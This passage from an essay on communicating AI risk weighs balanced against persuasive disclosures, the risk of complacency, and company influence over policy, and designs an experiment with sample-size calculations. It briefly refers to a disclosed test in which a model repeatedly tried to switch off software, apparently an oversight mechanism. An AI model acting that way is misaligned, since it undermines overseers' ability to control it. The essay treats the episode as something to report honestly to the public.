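A message can stir emotion without being manipulative. An accurate account of the Hugging Face break-in will frighten some people, and Oxman and colleagues think people should know when a situation is serious. They also accept some persuasion, which they think is easier to justify when the danger is great and falls on other people, and harder when the benefits of the recommended action are uncertain. With AI, the enormous possible harm favours persuasion, but the unclear value of most remedies counts against it. A company can therefore justify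 strong language about a documented break-in more easily than strong language in favour of a particular law.

A balanced disclosure may win less support than a persuasive one. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of message in two British experiments. The balanced versions included risks as well as benefits, described the uncertainty and the quality of the evidence, and corrected likely misunderstandings. In the experiment on COVID-19 vaccines, people trusted the two versions about equally, and their intentions to get vaccinated did not differ. In the experiment on nuclear power, people trusted the balanced version more, but the persuasive one produced more support for nuclear power.

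A campaigner who cared only about the next vote might therefore choose the persuasive text. AI companies have more reason to protect their credibility, because they will publish many more disclosures and most of the public already distrusts them. Kerr and colleagues also found that balance increased trust most among people who were sceptical or neutral about the subject, but they did not name the source of either message. A balanced page from OpenAI might earn less trust than the same page from a stranger.

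In the research that Kerr and colleagues review, admitting uncertainty with a numerical range usually did not reduce trust, but saying vaguely that there was "some uncertainty" sometimes did. A company is therefore probably better off writing "The model still tried in 31 of 300 runs" than "challenges remain".

### Complacency

One objection to telling people about remedies is that they may become complacent. A young person interviewed for *Views on climate change, climate action and mental health, in young people* thought hopeful messages make people less inclined to change by suggesting that "things are already getting better". Some Australians in *Understanding what Australians find fearful and hopeful about climate change* hoped for technology that would spare people from changing their habits. The AI equivalent would be hoping that engineers will solve the problem without voters having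 to think about it.

The experiments give this worry some support. According to *Interindividual differences in environmentally relevant positive trait affect impacts sustainable behavior*, messages meant to inspire hope about the climate have sometimes made people more willing to act, sometimes had no effect, and sometimes made the danger seem smaller. Feldman and Hart's climate articles raised hope but also reduced fear. In the Oxford experiment on AI, people who felt more hopeful were less likely to want a pause.

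*Hopium or empowering hope?*, a meta-analysis of climate research, found that hope about specific actions went with more engagement, while hope that came from denying the problem went with less. These were correlations, so engagement may have produced the hope. In the smaller number of experiments, messages that society could solve the problem made little difference, while messages about what the reader could do looked more promising.

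The risk of complacency is therefore a stronger objection to version B than to version C. Readers of B learn that capable people are dealing with the problem, which is a reason to leave it to them, whereas readers of C learn that the model still tries to switch off the software and that other companies don't have to prevent such behavior. Some readers of C will relax anyway because the company has made a change. Putting the unsolved part directly after the repair, in the same sentence if possible, should reduce this effect, though nobody has tested this on an AI disclosure.

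If a company published only the danger and left out its fixes, readers would have an inaccurate idea of the danger. This would prevent complacency, but their concern would not be constructive, however strong it was.

### The discloser's preferred policy

The company that chooses which remedies to mention also influences which policies the public demands. In his essay, Amodei makes five proposals for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and government power to block dangerous training or releases. He also rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". If Anthropic ended its next alarming system card with these five proposals under the heading "What you can do", a reader might never learn that other people want a pause.

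In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned, and that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself. Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Amodei compares outside monitoring of AI companies to bank regulation, but Karpf objects that bank regulators are effective because the government can impose serious penalties.

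Version C fails this test too. The invented company named one bill, and a reader can't tell whether it was the strictest bill on offer or the one the company's lobbyists had written. Three changes would help:

- The company could list every major proposal awaiting a decision that bears on the result, including those it opposes.
- It could state its own position and how much it has spent on lobbying.
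- It could leave the section on who can act to someone else, such as a legislature's research staff.

The list doesn't need to include every idea. The principles that Kerr and colleagues tested call for balance but not false balance, so a bill scheduled for a vote deserves more space than a proposal with no sponsor. The research staff will have biases too, but they don't sell AI models.

Agreement from critics is another way to tell whether a proposal merely suits the company. Lifland wants AI companies to pause research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Amodei rejects such a pause, but Lifland still supports mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate" but agrees with Amodei that states should be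 free to pass stricter laws and that companies should remain liable for harm. A summary could report this agreement as well as the dispute over a pause.

This objection doesn't justify leaving out remedies. A company that publishes only the danger also influences policy, because readers who see no other choice may leave the solution to the company.

### The missing experiment

To find out whether information about who can act prevents fatalism about AI, researchers could randomly assign people to read one of four texts about the same real disclosure:

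| | No account of who can act | True account of who can act |
|---|---|---|
| **Milder threat** | What the model did, in neutral language | The same, with a pending decision and how to comment on it |
| **Stronger threat** | The same events, with the serious harm they could lead to | The same, with the pending decision and how to comment |

Texts that omit the account of who can act should replace it with neutral background of the same length. Otherwise people might respond to the extra reading rather than its content. All four texts should be true, since inventing a dangerous incident or a promising bill would mislead participants about a real political issue.

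*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) surveyed people before and after they read a packet about AI. One group read only about severe risks to society, so that the researchers could check whether a single session could change people's views at all. The new experiment would need a similar check that the stronger text frightened people and that the account of who can act made action seem more worthwhile.

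It should have three main outcomes:

- *Fatalism*: participants estimate the chance of a catastrophe if governments do nothing more, and again if they adopt strict rules. They also rate statements such as "Nothing that people or governments do will change how AI turns out".
- *Comprehension*: a short quiz covers what the model did, whether the test was staged, how often the behaviour appeared and what remains unsolved.
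- *A real action*: participants can send a comment to the body making the decision. The researchers count comments for and against the proposal, because otherwise they would be measuring agreement with one policy.

#### How many people it would need

The most important result would be an *interaction*, meaning that the account of who can act has a larger effect when the threat is stronger. For example, if that account lowered fatalism by 0.20 standard deviations among readers of the stronger text and by 0.05 among readers of the milder one, the interaction would be 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 standard deviations.

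Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists (80% *power*) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when it doesn't. These choices put the numbers 0.84 and 1.96 into the formula. For a simple difference of 0.15 between two groups, the number of people in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.15² ≈ 700

The 2 is there because both groups' averages contain random error. An interaction involves four averages, so it contains twice as much random variation:

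n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.15² ≈ 1,400

The experiment would need about 1,400 people for each text, or 5,600 in all, compared with 1,400 in all for the simple difference. An experiment with 200 people per text could easily miss a real effect.

Detecting an effect on comments would require more people because few participants are likely to send one. Only around 3% of the people in Battiston and colleagues' experiment signed a real petition. If 5% of people sent a comment after reading the stronger threat with the account of who can act, and 3% did after reading each of the other three texts, researchers would need about 2,650 people per text for an 80% chance of detecting the interaction. With 1,400 per text, the chance would be only slightly above 50%.

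Measuring whether fatalism lasts would be even harder. About a quarter of the participants in Goldwert and colleagues' climate experiment answered a follow-up survey two weeks later. At that rate, researchers would have to recruit 22,400 people to get 5,600 follow-up responses.

Two more groups would make the results much more useful. One would read about an unrelated subject, which would show whether the threat alone makes people more fatalistic. The other would read the stronger threat followed by a vague reassurance, as in version B, which would test the complacency objection. With 1,400 people in each of the six groups, the total would be 8,400, fewer than in several of the climate experiments.

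If the stronger threat alone raised fatalism, people who want companies to publish less would have their first direct evidence. If the account of who can act removed that increase, companies could prevent the harm by adding a paragraph with that information. If the account reduced fatalism but didn't lead people to send more comments, it would have made them more hopeful without producing any pressure.
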